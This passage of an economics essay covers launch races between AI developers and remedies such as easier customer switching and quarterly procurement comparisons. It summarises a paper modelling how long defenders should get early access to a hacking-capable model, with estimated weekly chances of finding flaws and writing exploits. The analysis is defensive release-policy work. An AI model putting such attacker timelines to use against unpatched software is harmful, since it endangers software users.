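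*The gastro fellowship match after five years* (2011), a review by Deborah Proctor and colleagues, found considerable progress, although they were still monitoring violations. In 2026 hospitals filled 755 of the 759 posts offered through the match, according to Becker's ASC's *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match*. The right to withdraw began with the match, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Still, cheating brought no gain under the doctors' rule, whereas the clerks' start dates had left every judge with the same reason to cheat. Removing the gain from moving early works better than announcing a date, unless someone can refuse those who move early, as the FDA could with covid vaccines.

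AI customers resemble the applicants. If the first developer's customers can easily leave when the second launches, the first gains less by hurrying. Suppose that in Choi and colleagues' game the first firm signs up everyone, and that those free to leave split evenly between the two firms once the second arrives. With the numbers used earlier, both firms wait if more than 72% of customers are free to leave, and both rush if fewer than 44% are. Between those shares, each firm does what it expects the other to do.

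A government could raise that percentage by limiting long exclusive contracts and requiring developers to let customers take their data and settings with them. Many individual subscribers can already cancel within a month, so the rules would matter most for businesses that have built software around one model. The rules would have less effect on the news coverage and investment that also go to whoever is first.

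Such rules may also carry less legal risk than an agreement to wait, because developers would not have to discuss launch dates with each other. They could still face lawsuits, as the doctors' match did when a class action claimed that it held down salaries. Courts dismissed the case, and Niederle and Roth found that gastroenterologists in training earned no less without a match than doctors in comparable specialties earned with one.

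### A second paper on the same discovery

Scientific journals have tried to help the second team. The losing teams that Hill and Stein studied got fewer citations and fewer places in top journals, and editors can influence the second. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a study published within the previous six months, instead of rejecting them for lack of novelty.

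It isn't known whether such policies make scientists take more care. They can't restore the lost citations, and a scientist who fears being beaten may not know about them or may want to publish in a different journal. But even partial protection could help. In the earlier calculation, if journals halved the 21% loss, a team that expects a rival once every unit of time would work until time 1.77 instead of 1.44, raising the quality of its work from 0.76 to 0.83.

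Large customers and the people who run public rankings could take on the editors' role for AI. A government department that buys AI services could announce that it will compare every model launched in a given quarter before choosing one. A developer could then spend three more weeks on testing without hurting its chances with that customer, as long as it still launched within the quarter. Developers would still hurry to meet the deadline, so the buyer should also ask for test results and reject models that lack them. This would not require a law, but one department is a small part of the market.

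### Giving defenders a head start

Restricted access can protect the public without keeping a model from everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a developer should let defenders use a model that is good at hacking before attackers can get it. The paper describes a race over each software flaw. Defenders must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers need only find the flaw, or work it out from a shipped patch, and write a program that exploits it.

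Attackers and defenders each take one action a week, and the quality of their AI model determines their chance of success. With Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance is 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit, so attackers need on average 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about seven weeks. Defenders with the same model need about ten weeks to ship a patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly twelve weeks, and defenders usually finish first. Early models favoured defenders even without a head start. By the same arithmetic, defenders using OpenAI's GPT-4o would have taken 35 weeks and attackers 39.

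The developer in the model can release to everyone at once, give defenders a head start of up to 48 weeks, or release to nobody. Its payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a cost for each week of delay. A head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulated cases, depending on which of four successive AI model upgrades the simulation covered. For the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the share was 95% and the median head start was 12 weeks. With two flaws to fix instead of one, the best head start was 24 weeks.

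These percentages depend on estimates made by an AI model. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. In each role, it used benchmark results and the developers' own reports to estimate the weekly chances of success for five AI models. They treated the differences between the experts' estimates as the uncertainty, drew 150 random sets of chances for each upgrade, and solved the game for each set.

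So "95%" means that the conclusion survived most disagreements among five versions of the same AI. It isn't the chance that a head start is right in the real world, because the five versions probably share mistakes. The researchers also had no data on the loss from delay. They set it at a twentieth of the weekly damage from an unpatched flaw, choosing from the range of values for which a limited head start beats both extremes in a test case. For the Mythos upgrade, a head start stayed best at every value they tried, which is more reassuring.

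The model's weaker assumption is that the developer cares about damage to defenders as much as they do. The 24-week head start improves the defenders' welfare by 3.48 and lowers the developer's own payoff by 1.2. A developer that counted only a third of the defenders' benefit would value it at 1.16, less than its own loss, and so would prefer an immediate general launch to waiting 24 weeks. A shorter head start might still be worthwhile.

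Competition between developers would shorten the head start further, but Landolt and colleagues leave that to future work. Qi argues that a larger first-mover advantage reduces both the number of stages in a release and the time a model spends in limited use. A developer that gives its model to a tenth of the market forgoes nine-tenths of a leader's income during that stage. At date 2.40 in Qi's example, the lost income is 0.45 if the first launcher gets 70% of the market and 0.35 if it gets 55%. Qi only sketches the proof, but the result agrees with Landolt and colleagues' finding that the best head start shrinks as delay becomes more expensive. Easier switching between models would therefore also make staged access easier to sustain.

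Developers have already found one way to lose less when they withhold a dangerous ability. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Fable 5 then passed most hacking requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could earn money from a general launch while withholding most of the dangerous ability, as long as the safeguards held.

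### When an outsider publishes weights

Nobody could list a bitcoin fund on an American exchange without the SEC's approval or sell a generic drug without the FDA's, but developers abroad can publish model weights without any such approval. If regulators made AI developers wait for a common launch date and a comparable open model came out first, customers could switch to it at once, and the waiting companies would press for an earlier date. Shared first place has the same weakness, since an outsider has no reason to wait for the first permitted day.

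Easier switching is a more promising remedy. In the earlier case where an open release took a fifth of the profits of firms that waited and nothing from firms that had launched, both firms rushed, because a firm earned 0.384 by launching alone but only 0.352 if both waited. If firms that waited recovered half of that loss once the better product was out, waiting together would earn each firm 0.396, so both could again wait. But a right to cancel a contract won't bring back a customer that has retrained the open model on its own data and runs it on its own machines.

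A buyer that compares all the models released in a quarter can add the open one to the list. Even if it chooses the open model, the buyer has given the other developers no reason to rush.

Staged access is useful only while open models are less capable than the restricted one. Defenders with Mythos Preview would need about ten weeks on average to ship a patch for one flaw, and it would take nine more for every user to install it, 19 in all. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months, or 17 to 30 weeks, in hacking. A 12-week head start fits within that lag, but one of 24 weeks might not. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, the developer may as well end the restriction, though it would still have reason to give defenders its next model early.
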